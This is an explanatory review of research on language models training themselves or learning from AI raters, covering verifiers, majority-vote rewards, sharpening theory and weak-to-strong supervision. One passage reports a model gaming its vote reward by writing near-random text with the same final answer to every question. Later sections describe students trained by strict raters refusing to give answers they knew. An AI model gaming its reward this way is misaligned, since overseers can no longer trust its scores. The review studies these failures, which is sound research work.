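A right-or-wrong label doesn't show where a solution fails. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) got more detailed criticism from a model by showing it the reference solution. A model can often find a mistake it would otherwise miss when it can compare the solution with a correct one.

Two copies of Qwen3-8B served as teacher and student. Both criticised the same attempted solution, but only the teacher saw the reference. The student learned to match the teacher's verdicts and feedback by on-policy distillation, with an extra reward for verdicts that agreed with the known final answer. After training, the student could criticise solutions without a reference. It then served as the verifier for another copy, the generator, which revised a solution each time the verifier rejected it, for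 up to 20 rounds.

On hard mathematics problems, which the original model had solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, accuracy after the last round was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On science questions that the model had failed in every earlier attempt, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 1.5% without verification. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 8.0% on these questions, but it answered without the rounds of checking and revision.

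Some of this benefit came from the verifier's comments rather than its verdicts. In one test on the hard mathematics problems, Wu and Raghunathan always used the correct verdict and varied only the comments. Comments from an untrained verifier added 5.2 points over just telling the generator that its solution seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2.

Next they trained the generator inside this loop, keeping the verifier's weights fixed. They started from a version that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, and rewarded it when its final revision matched the known answer. Afterwards, the generator's first attempts improved even without a verifier, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest ones. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps gave no improvement.

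But most of that improvement didn't depend on training the verifier. The researchers repeated the experiment with the generator criticising its own work and no reference solutions. With both sets of problems combined, they found:

| Generator | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in the loop | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Trained with its own criticism | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Trained with the trained verifier's criticism | 31.2% | 43.3% |

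Training with its own criticism raised the generator's first-attempt score by 6.1 points. The trained verifier added only 1.4 more, for a total gain of 7.5, although it made a larger difference after 20 rounds. Practice at revising in response to criticism helped the first attempts most. Because the verifier and generator had separate weights, this part of the study doesn't test whether a model solves problems better after learning to judge. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is more direct evidence for that.

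Neither study shows that a model can improve from its own verdicts alone, because both used an outside source to determine which answers were right. Chen and colleagues took every label from a reference answer. Wu and Raghunathan correctly describe the version with self-criticism as not using reference solutions, but its reward still came from the known final answer.

### Turning recognised facts into stated ones

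Training might teach a model to state a fact that it could previously only recognise. That would add an ability but no new facts, so it would not break the limit on a closed loop.

Some evidence suggests that training can bring out stored facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on rare facts helped models state common facts they previously couldn't. The training and test facts involved different relations (such as "author of" and "spouse of"), so the models couldn't have learned the test answers during training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also studies reinforcement learning for recall, but requires the model to answer without writing out any reasoning. In both papers, the reward comes from comparing each answer with a reference. A developer may therefore need correct answers for only some facts to make others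 easier to recall, but this still differs from training a model on its own verdicts.

Davidson and colleagues didn't test self-training, so their experiments don't show whether a model can use its better recognition to train itself. If a model sometimes states a fact correctly, filtering its answers could make the correct one more common. Otherwise, someone has to supply the correct answer for the model to recognise.

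A developer could, for instance, give the model a list of possible answers and train it on those it accepts. But a rater that does well on pairs of answers can do badly on a long list. Suppose a list has one right answer and 99 wrong ones, and the model again accepts 80% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones. On average it will accept about 12 wrong answers, so only about 6% of the accepted answers will be right. Keeping only the highest-scoring answer would help if that answer is the right one, as it sometimes was with the classifier in *Inside-Out*.

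Facts that have changed pose another problem. If the list includes both a country's former and current prime minister, a model in the "multi-verse" state may accept both as the current one. Training on the accepted answers could then bring back an outdated answer the model had stopped giving.

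## What does a model gain when it is its own only rater?

In the strictest form of self-rating, the only score comes from the model's own assessment of its answers, with no answer key, human label or second model. A model trained this way can learn to give in one attempt an answer that it would otherwise find only by writing many answers and comparing them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. They accept that a closed loop cannot add information the model lacks, and explain the gain as saved computation.

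### The target of sharpening

The score could be the model's verdict when asked to judge an answer, or how often it gives that answer. Huang and colleagues prove their results for a simpler score, the logarithm of the probability that the original model *f_0* gives to the whole answer:

*r*(*y* | *x*) = log *f_0*(*y* | *x*).

The best answer to prompt *x* under this score, *y_top*(*x*), is the original model's most probable one. A trained model *f* is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, for prompts drawn at random,

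P[ *f*(*y_top*(*x*) | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, for example, the trained model must give the original model's top-rated answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. The definition doesn't require that answer to be correct.

Finding the model's favourite answer can be hard, even though computing the probability of any given answer is easy. Suppose a model starts its answer with "The" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time. After "The" it has three equally likely ways to continue, and after "Canberra" it always stops. Choosing the most probable token at each step gives an answer with a probability of 20%, but the most probable whole answer is "Canberra", at 40%. Once a single answer has more than half the probability, choosing token by token always finds it, so training only has to bring δ below one half.

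### How many samples it takes

A developer who finds the favourite by sampling depends on how often the original model writes it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

*C* = average over prompts of 1 / *f_0*(*y_top*(*x*) | *x*).

If the favourite makes up half of the samples on every prompt, *C* is 2. For long answers it can be enormous. An answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a probability of about 0.7%, which makes *C* about 150. If each token has a probability of 95%, *C* is about 140 billion. (Huang and colleagues also have a looser version of the theory, which accepts answers almost as probable as the favourite and needs far less coverage.)

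In the hardest cases, any method that only samples answers from the original model and reads off their probabilities needs, up to a constant factor, at least

*C* × log *M* / (ε² × (1 + log(*C*/ε)))

samples, where *M* is the number of different models that training could produce. Fine-tuning the student on the most probable of several samples comes close to this limit. The number of samples it needs grows in the same way with *C* and ε, apart from logarithmic factors, provided the student is able to represent the selected answers. A variant that draws more samples for some prompts than for others does better, with 1/ε in place of 1/ε².

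Reinforcement learning can also reach the same target. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. A β of 0.5 cubes and rescales the probabilities, so three answers at 50%, 30% and 20% move to about 78%, 17% and 5%. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer that was originally most likely.

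A basic version of this method also depends on coverage and needs a clear margin between the favourite answer and the runner-up. A version that deliberately explores unlikely answers can avoid the coverage condition. It can look up the original model's probability for any answer it proposes, and it uses what it learns about some answers to predict the scores of others. Huang and colleagues show that this can save an exponential number of samples, but their example is a simple class of models, far from a real language model. Exploration can therefore reach answers that the original model rates highly but that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

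In experiments by Huang and colleagues, choosing the most probable of 50 samples beat ordinary random sampling for every combination of model and task. Results against token-by-token choice were mixed, partly because short answers tend to be more probable and leave out useful reasoning. They then fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the selected answers. Its accuracy rose by 19% on a set of competition maths problems, 12% on a logic test and 2% on school maths, relative to the original model's token-by-token answers. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. Mistral-7B gained 9% on the competition problems, but about 90% of its training went to recovering from an early drop.

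### A worked example

Suppose that on 60% of questions a model's most frequent answer is right and makes up half of its samples. On the other 40%, the right answer makes up a fifth of the samples and a wrong answer is more frequent. Training then moves all the probability to the most frequent answer:

| Questions | Share of all questions | Right before training | Right after full sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
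| Right answer is most frequent | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Wrong answer is most frequent | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 38% | 60% |

Average accuracy rises by 22 points without any new information. A user who asked the original model each question many times and took the most frequent answer would already have been right on 60% of them.

In exchange, the model loses the benefit of repeated attempts. Before training, ten attempts would include at least one right answer on about 96% of questions. After training, the model gets 40% of questions wrong on every attempt.

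The outcome also depends on the mix of questions. With the same sampling rates, sharpening raises accuracy only if the right answer is the model's most frequent answer on more than about 29% of questions. If that share were 20%, accuracy would fall from 26% to 20%.

### Training on votes

In practice, developers often use a vote as the score, as in R-Zero, and give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most frequent one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models this way on the test questions themselves, without using the correct answers. Each vote used 64 samples, and the model trained on 32 of them. The table gives accuracy before and after training on three mathematics tests and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

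| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains on mathematics are large, although AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. The science questions, which rely more on facts, improved much less.

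Part of the gain probably isn't mathematical. Zuo and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its answers to the easiest problems were the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, with answers averaging 624 tokens. Since the model initially did worse on the easiest problems than on harder ones, the mathematics probably wasn't the obstacle. It may have kept writing after giving its answer or run out of tokens, in which case it could improve a lot by learning to stop.

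On AIME 2024, the vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of individual answers received the same reward as if they had been scored against the true answer. When the vote picked a wrong answer, most wrong answers still differed from it, so they correctly received zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and see it as a main reason the method works on hard questions.

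This explains why bad votes do limited harm, but not how they could help. When the vote is wrong, only wrong answers earn a positive reward, so training on that question still favours the mistake, even if most of the rewards are accurate.

### How long the gains last

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used votes in longer training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the model separately on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other competition questions. With each training set, peak accuracy was about double the original model's. With two of the sets, it matched the peak accuracy from training on the true answers.

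The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while training on true answers kept improving it. At the same point, the model's reward from its own votes jumped, because it had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This strategy is ideal under a voting reward, since samples that all agree earn full marks.

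Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided this collapse in three ways. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on the 1% of problems, about 170, for which they had the true answers. Another was to train only on the third of the problems where the vote was most decisive, which kept the model improving through three passes over the data. The last was to take all the votes from the original model before training and never update them.

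Fixed votes gave about the same peak accuracy and more stable training, so at least in these runs, most of the gain didn't require updated votes. This counts against Zuo and colleagues' view that the method succeeds partly because the votes improve along with the model.

Other methods reward confidence directly. One common reward is the negative of the model's average uncertainty about its next token, so a 90-to-10 split between two tokens gets a higher reward than a 50-to-50 split, even if the token at 90% is wrong.

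He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared votes with several confidence scores. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Training on small sets of questions avoided this collapse, even when every initial vote was wrong. Shafayat and colleagues found the same stability on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each question, after which it has nothing more to learn from the votes. A large set keeps supplying new questions, and giving the same answer to all of them becomes an easy way to earn the reward.

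Newer methods make the votes more reliable, but only against chance errors unless they bring in outside help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these errors from bias. More samples would correct a vote that a wrong answer won by chance, but not one where the model favours the wrong answer, as it does on 40% of the questions in the worked example. Bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so the paper's method addresses chance errors by making smaller updates when a vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses bias by letting an outside tool correct a popular wrong answer, so the model is no longer its own only rater.

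### Gains from random rewards

A model trained on its own votes might improve for reasons unrelated to those votes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Shafayat and colleagues used throughout. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards based on the true answers raised it by 29.1. A large gain on this test is therefore weak evidence that this model's votes identified the right answers.

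The same experiment gave little or no gain with Llama and OLMo-2 models, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Mao and colleagues found with their two OLMo-2 snapshots that earlier training matters even within one model family.

One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model couldn't have memorised. Rewards for correct answers improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

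*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions this explanation and connects the gains to falling uncertainty. The usual training algorithms limit how much one update can change a probability, so updates from random rewards may mainly affect how spread out the model's answers are, without adding information about which are right. If so, random rewards can also sharpen a model. The experiment would still undermine the claim that votes supplied a useful signal about correctness, but it would support the idea that a model can improve just by concentrating on answers it already prefers.

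The votes look more useful outside the Qwen2.5 family. Llama-3.1-8B gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 in the experiment by Zuo and colleagues, whereas random rewards did little for Llama models. The experiments used different settings, so this comparison is rough. A much better test would run both kinds of reward on the same model, with new questions.

### A model of the ceiling

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict where self-training stops. They track two quantities. *U_s* is the model's uncertainty about an answer it writes directly, measured by the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. *U_v* is its uncertainty about an answer it selects from several samples with the help of its own verdicts. The difference, *G* = *U_s* − *U_v*, drives the improvement:

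d*U_s*/d*t* = −α(*kG* − *b*)

d*U_v*/d*t* = −β(*kG* − *b*).

Time *t* counts passes over the training data, and the other letters are constants estimated from each run. The equations assume that α is larger than β, so direct answers improve faster than selected ones and the gap shrinks. The solution is

*U_s*(*t*) = *U_s*(∞) + *A* e^(−*k*(α − β)*t*), with *A* = α(*G*(0) − *b*/*k*) / (α − β).

Uncertainty therefore falls quickly at first and then levels off, and *A* is the total improvement. For example, suppose *U_s* starts at 1.0, α is twice β, and *b* is zero. If *U_v* starts at 0.8, *U_s* ends at 0.6. If *U_v* starts at 0.6, which doubles the gap, *U_s* ends at 0.2.

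Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten passes of training with Phi-4-mini, and the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on competition maths and from 73.4% to 88.5% on school maths. In a separate test with a model of 1 billion weights, the fitted decay rate was 0.244 per pass. At that rate, half of the possible improvement comes within three passes and about 91% within ten. Song and colleagues saw improvement stall sooner, within two or three rounds of training.

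The good fit is weaker support than it looks, because an exponential curve fits many processes that slow down and level off. The equations also describe uncertainty rather than correctness, so they can't produce the rise and fall in accuracy seen with votes. A model that confidently gives the same wrong answer to every question has very low uncertainty. The fitted ceiling may help a developer decide when more training is pointless, but the developer still needs true answers to find out whether accuracy has started to fall.

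### A guarantee over repeated rounds

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a proof that repeated rounds succeed where a single one may fail. In this work, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the log-probability score, but recompute it from the current model in each round. Their measure of the starting model's quality, κ_0, is the same as the coverage coefficient *C*. A round fails on a prompt if the new model gives its own most probable answer a probability of one half or less. For some hard cases, the failure rate after one round with *n* samples is at least on the order of

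√(κ_0 × log *M* / *n*),

where *M* is again the number of possible models. Halving this minimum takes four times as many samples.

For *T* rounds, they prove an upper limit on how often the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is

(1 / (γδ√*n*)) × [ 1/√*c* + √κ_0 / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T* − 1)/2) ].

Here γ measures the favourite's lead over the runner-up, and *c* is the lowest probability the favourite has on any prompt in any round, including the start. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model.

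Under their definitions, the benefit is much smaller than this suggests. The favourite's starting probability is at least *c*, so κ_0 is at most 1/*c*. The second term therefore never exceeds the first, and any number of extra rounds can at most halve the limit. With *c* at 0.01 and 10,000 samples per round, the expression in brackets is at most 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10.

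The proof also concerns only the model's confidence in its answers, not whether they are correct. The final model's most probable answer may differ from the original's, and both may be wrong. A model that always answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital would satisfy the guarantee, as would one that had collapsed to giving the same answer to every question. The theorem can therefore explain why self-rewarding makes a model more consistent, but it explains better answers only where the model is already more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones.

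### New ability or more reliable ability?

Simple sharpening doesn't explain one result. In the worked example, accuracy stops at 60%, which is what the original model's vote would achieve. But when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, its average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of the original model's vote. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B also ended above its original vote on the tests they compared. Training on one test also improved results on the others, so the model had learned more than a list of preferred answers.

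This could happen without new knowledge because the model uses the same weights for every question. Suppose that on the harder questions a model works step by step in 40% of its attempts, and half of those attempts are right. In the other 60% it guesses quickly and always makes the same mistake. The right answer appears in only 20% of attempts, so it loses the vote to that mistake. If careful answers win the votes on easier questions, training may make the model work step by step more often on all questions. Once it does so in 80% of attempts at the harder questions, the right answer appears 40% of the time and the old mistake only 20%, so the right answer wins the vote. This requires training on the easier questions to have a stronger effect than training on the wrong answers that win votes on the harder ones.

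In this example the model does better than its original vote, but it hasn't exceeded what it could already do, because it was giving the right answer in a fifth of its attempts. A vote counts only the most popular answer, so it underestimates what a model can sometimes produce. Huang and colleagues found that most of their models gave at least one right answer in 50 attempts on most questions, although lucky guesses raise this result on the multiple-choice and true-or-false tests.

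The evidence therefore fits the view that self-training mostly makes existing ability more reliable. That view explains why gains depend heavily on the starting model, why random rewards can produce some of the same gains, and why Song and colleagues found that, given many attempts at each question, models solved fewer questions at least once after self-training. Greater reliability still helps a user who asks only once, and a model that makes fewer mistakes at each step may solve longer problems it almost never solved before. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

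If a self-trained model regularly solved fresh problems that the original failed in thousands of attempts, that would be stronger evidence of new ability. Comparing the trained model with the original's average score or majority vote can't establish this.

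## Does a student copy its rater's knowledge, and can it surpass it?

A model that rates its own answers can't gain facts it doesn't already have. A separate rater may have such facts, and the copying objection assumes that its scores pass both those facts and its mistakes on to the student. Yue and Vance tested this assumption most directly. In their experiments, a rater's knowledge of individual answers barely affected what a student did on new questions, while its bias against a whole kind of question spread widely.

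### One task, many raters

They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Over 814 reinforcement learning runs, they mainly varied the rater. A typical run used 750 questions for training, each seen about five times, and about 750 others for testing. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5.

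Two of the raters used the correct answers. One was an answer key, and the other was an AI model with the reference answer in its prompt. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model than the students, rated without the reference answers, as did five AI models with 8 to 13 billion weights, about the size of the students. The researchers also built a rater that used only the student's own answers and no outside knowledge. Before training, the student answered each question 32 times, and if at least 20 answers agreed, that answer counted as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

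The small AI raters were too lenient at first. They give a probability that an answer is correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B rater accepted 70% to 80% of the students' answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer almost everything. The researchers therefore also tried higher thresholds, at which a rater accepted only 50% or 35% of answers.

The table shows results on PopQA, one of the three question sets. The score is the reward recomputed from ground truth and multiplied by 100, so a student that always said "I don't know" would get 50. The last two columns show how often the trained student refused to name capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that it knew before training.

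| Rater | Qwen score | Llama score | Capitals refused, Qwen | Capitals refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| AI rater with the reference answer | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Student's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, threshold 0.5 | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
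| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 50% | 70.4 | 74.3 | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

(The averages leave out runs that ended with the student answering "I don't know" to almost everything.)

### How much of the rater's knowledge reached the student

A student may score higher only because it learned to abstain when unsure, without learning anything the rater knew. To check this, Yue and Vance had the untrained model answer every test question 32 times, then abstain on the questions where its answers agreed least, exactly as often as the trained student abstained. A student that had absorbed its rater's knowledge should beat this simple rule.

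No group of students clearly beat the rule. Averaged over both models and all the question sets, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below it. Sonnet's students scored 0.3 points above it and those of the rater with the reference answer 1.0 above, but both of these differences could be due to chance. Higher scores were possible, since Qwen would have scored 79.2 on PopQA if it had answered exactly when it was right, but training with the answer key brought it only to 71.4. The students learned to drop some wrong answers that they used to give consistently, but they also dropped some consistent right answers, which were six times as common.

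An average could still hide some learning if the student gained new facts and lost others. The researchers therefore followed each question from the untrained model to the trained one. Per 100 new questions, they found:

| Rater | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Net gain compared with own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
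| AI rater with the reference answer | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Student's own vote | 0.8 | 1.1 | – |

Training the student on its own vote changed a few answers, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, even though the vote contained no information about the correct answers beyond what the student supplied. Training with a rater that had the correct answers fixed about one more answer per hundred questions.

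The rater's mistakes about single answers carried over just as little to new questions. In one set of runs, the rater was a program that accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern that a model could learn. After training, 83% to 85% of the student's wrong answers to the training questions were ones the program accepted, so the student had memorised them. On new questions the share was 35% to 36%, which is what chance would produce.

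Scoring can only select among answers the student already gives, and the rater is absent when the student faces a new question. Learning one fact also teaches the student little about others. For example, a student that learns to prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia still knows no more about the capital of Kazakhstan.

The student can carry over only what a new question has in common with the old ones, and one such thing is the student's own confidence. The researchers used the same 750 questions, with correct labels, to train a simple classifier that predicts from the untrained model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. Using the classifier's predictions to decide when to abstain scored within 0.4 points of training with the answer key on two question sets, and four to six points higher on the third. So the untrained model already had the information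 about when to abstain, and training made it act on that information.

The form of an answer also carries over, since it doesn't depend on the question. Under the OLMo-2 rater, Llama began to answer one question set in full sentences, and its answers became about twice as long. Of the questions it answered and had previously got wrong, it now got about a third right, compared with 12% under the answer key. This benefit came from the AI rater's preference for a style, not from its knowledge of the answers.

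### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

Third, a rater's errors on one kind of question carry over to the student, and this effect was large. Yue and Vance noticed that small AI raters often rejected correct capitals of former states, so they wrote 270 test questions about such states. Llama knew 187 of the answers before training. The 750 training questions included 17 about former states, and Llama answered 12 of those correctly. When the Qwen3.5 rater accepted only 35% of answers, it rejected 11 of those 12. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire and Vienna for Austria-Hungary. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries.

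The rater often rejected correct answers to questions it could answer itself. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but its threshold was about 0.98. On another question set, when the researchers asked the same rater the questions directly, it correctly answered between 67% and 81% of those on which it had rejected a correct answer. Because the threshold was so high, slightly lower confidence on one kind of question led to many rejections.

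To confirm that the twelve verdicts caused the loss, the researchers copied the rater's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. They used a lenient threshold, at which the rater accepts as many answers as the answer key does. Over three runs of each kind, Llama refused an average of 5% of the former-state capitals when the list accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. Llama refused far more capitals in every run with the twelve rejected than in any run with them accepted.

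They repeated the test with a stricter list, copied from a different rater, and changed the number of rejected answers step by step:

| Rejected, out of the twelve | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Llama refused almost a third of these capitals even when none of the twelve were rejected, so strictness alone explains part of the loss. But four verdicts among 750 questions were enough to remove most of the category.

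The student didn't copy the rater's behaviour exactly either. The strict OLMo-2 rater rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The student it trained refused 89% of the time on former states and 5% on present-day ones, turning the rater's greater strictness about former states into something close to a rule.

The capitals were still in the model's weights. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", students of the strict Qwen3.5 rater correctly named 94% of the capitals they had refused to give. A developer could easily miss the problem, because students of the strict AI raters refused no more known answers overall than students trained with equally strict random rejections. They concentrated their refusals on certain kinds of question, such as those about capitals and those like "In what country is this place?" On new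 questions of the second kind that Llama had answered correctly and almost always consistently, students of the AI raters refused 83%, compared with 42% for students trained with random rejections and 3% for students trained with the answer key.

A rater's errors affect the student's answers to new questions much more when they follow a pattern the student can detect. Researchers tested this by placing errors in the ratings deliberately. When the rater rejected most correct answers to eight kinds of question, about 87% of the effect on training questions carried over to new ones. When the researchers spread such rejections over a random half of the questions of every kind, about 3% carried over.

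An answer key can also teach students to refuse too often. On one question set, the key listed so few acceptable wordings that it rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. These rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, and the students learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and scored slightly below the untrained model. Qwen answered "I don't know" to every question in four of six runs.

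### Does the rater need any knowledge?

Yue and Vance conclude that the rater needs no knowledge, because using the student's own vote gave almost the same score as using the answer key. Over six combinations of model and question set, the score with the vote was 0.2 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 higher. This method resembles the sharpening described earlier, except that the student also learns to abstain where its answers disagree.

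Their conclusion goes somewhat too far. The answer key was a poor rater on the question set where it rejected so many correct answers, so it was easier to match there. The vote did worse against better raters. On average, its students scored 2.0 points lower than Sonnet's students and 3.1 points lower than students of the rater with the reference answer.

The vote also depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. On the question set TriviaQA, when 20 to 25 of the 32 samples agreed, Qwen's answers were right only 47% of the time. Rewarding those answers taught it to answer too often, and it scored 3.4 points lower than when it was trained with the answer key. Raising the required agreement to 27 samples fixed this, but a developer needs some known correct answers to choose that threshold.

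Still, a developer who wants a model to abstain when unsure may do better with the model's own vote than with a strict AI rater of similar size. The model lost about a tenth of the former-state capitals with the vote and nearly all of them with the strict Qwen3.5 rater.

The finding that a student's knowledge stays almost unchanged applies to this training recipe, which is a narrow case. The experiment used short factual questions, the least favourable case for learning from scores because a student can transfer little from one question to the next. The runs lasted only 120 steps, and a penalty kept the students close to the untrained model. Without the penalty, 22% to 94% of answers to new questions changed, compared with 8% to 17% with it. In two such runs with a lenient rater, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 38.6%.

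Most settings also had only two to six runs, and results sometimes varied widely between them. With the Qwen3.5 rater at the lenient threshold, individual runs lost between 10% and 68% of the former-state capitals. The researchers couldn't test for a similar effect in open-ended requests because the raters' rejections there didn't concentrate on particular categories. The work is a recent preprint, and other groups have had little time to repeat it.

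### A student that outscored its rater

Scores can teach a student more in mathematics, because a method that solves one problem may solve others. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rater could improve a student that was already better than the rater at integration, the part of calculus that recovers a function from its rate of change. Integrating x·eˣ takes some insight, but anyone who can differentiate can check the answer, (x − 1)·eˣ, by confirming that its derivative is x·eˣ.

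The rater was GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. The student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek's outputs and scored 50% before this training. It practised on machine-written variants of integration problems. GPT-4o saw each problem and the student's final answer, but no reference solution, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. After training, the student scored 67%.

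The researchers checked the answers behind that result automatically instead of relying on GPT-4o's opinion. They could do this because the models had to write their answers in the format of SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. For the final figures they also marked answers by hand, because some correct answers contained formatting errors. Without the hand marking, a student that had only learned the format would seem to have learned calculus.

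The exam has only 20 problems, however, so the gain of 17 points is between three and four problems. Simonds and colleagues stopped the run because of the cost of using GPT-4o, while the student was still improving, so more training with this rater might have raised its score above 67%. In *LADDER* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, a 7-billion-weight model reached 73% on the same exam with a numerical checker as the rater, though the experiments differ in other ways too. A run with random rewards would help show how much of the gain came from GPT-4o's verdicts, since some Qwen2.5 models also improve under random rewards.

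The researchers also tried self-rating, using an ordinary Qwen2.5 7B model with a frozen copy of itself as the rater. The model scored 43% on a 20-problem exam, one percentage point above GPT-4o, which they describe as surpassing it. That lead is only a fifth of a problem, so the two models were effectively level.

GPT-4o's 42% measures how often it solves these problems, whereas training depends on how well it tells the student's right answers from the wrong ones. The rater's score therefore doesn't limit how well the student can do. The limits are the range of answers the student can produce and the mistakes the rater accepts.

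### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In those experiments the rater only scored the student's answers. In an older line of work, students imitated a weaker model's labels, which should favour copying even more. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they used a small model to supervise a large one.

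First they trained the small model on correct labels for a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This weak rater then labelled new examples, with some errors, and they trained the large student to predict its labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, and treated its accuracy as the ceiling. They measured success as the share of the gap that the student closed:

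performance gap recovered = (student − weak rater) / (ceiling − weak rater).

If the weak rater is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the rater and the ceiling. A student that copied its rater perfectly, mistakes included, would also be right 60% of the time and would recover none of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions, which made it less likely to adopt the rater's errors. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

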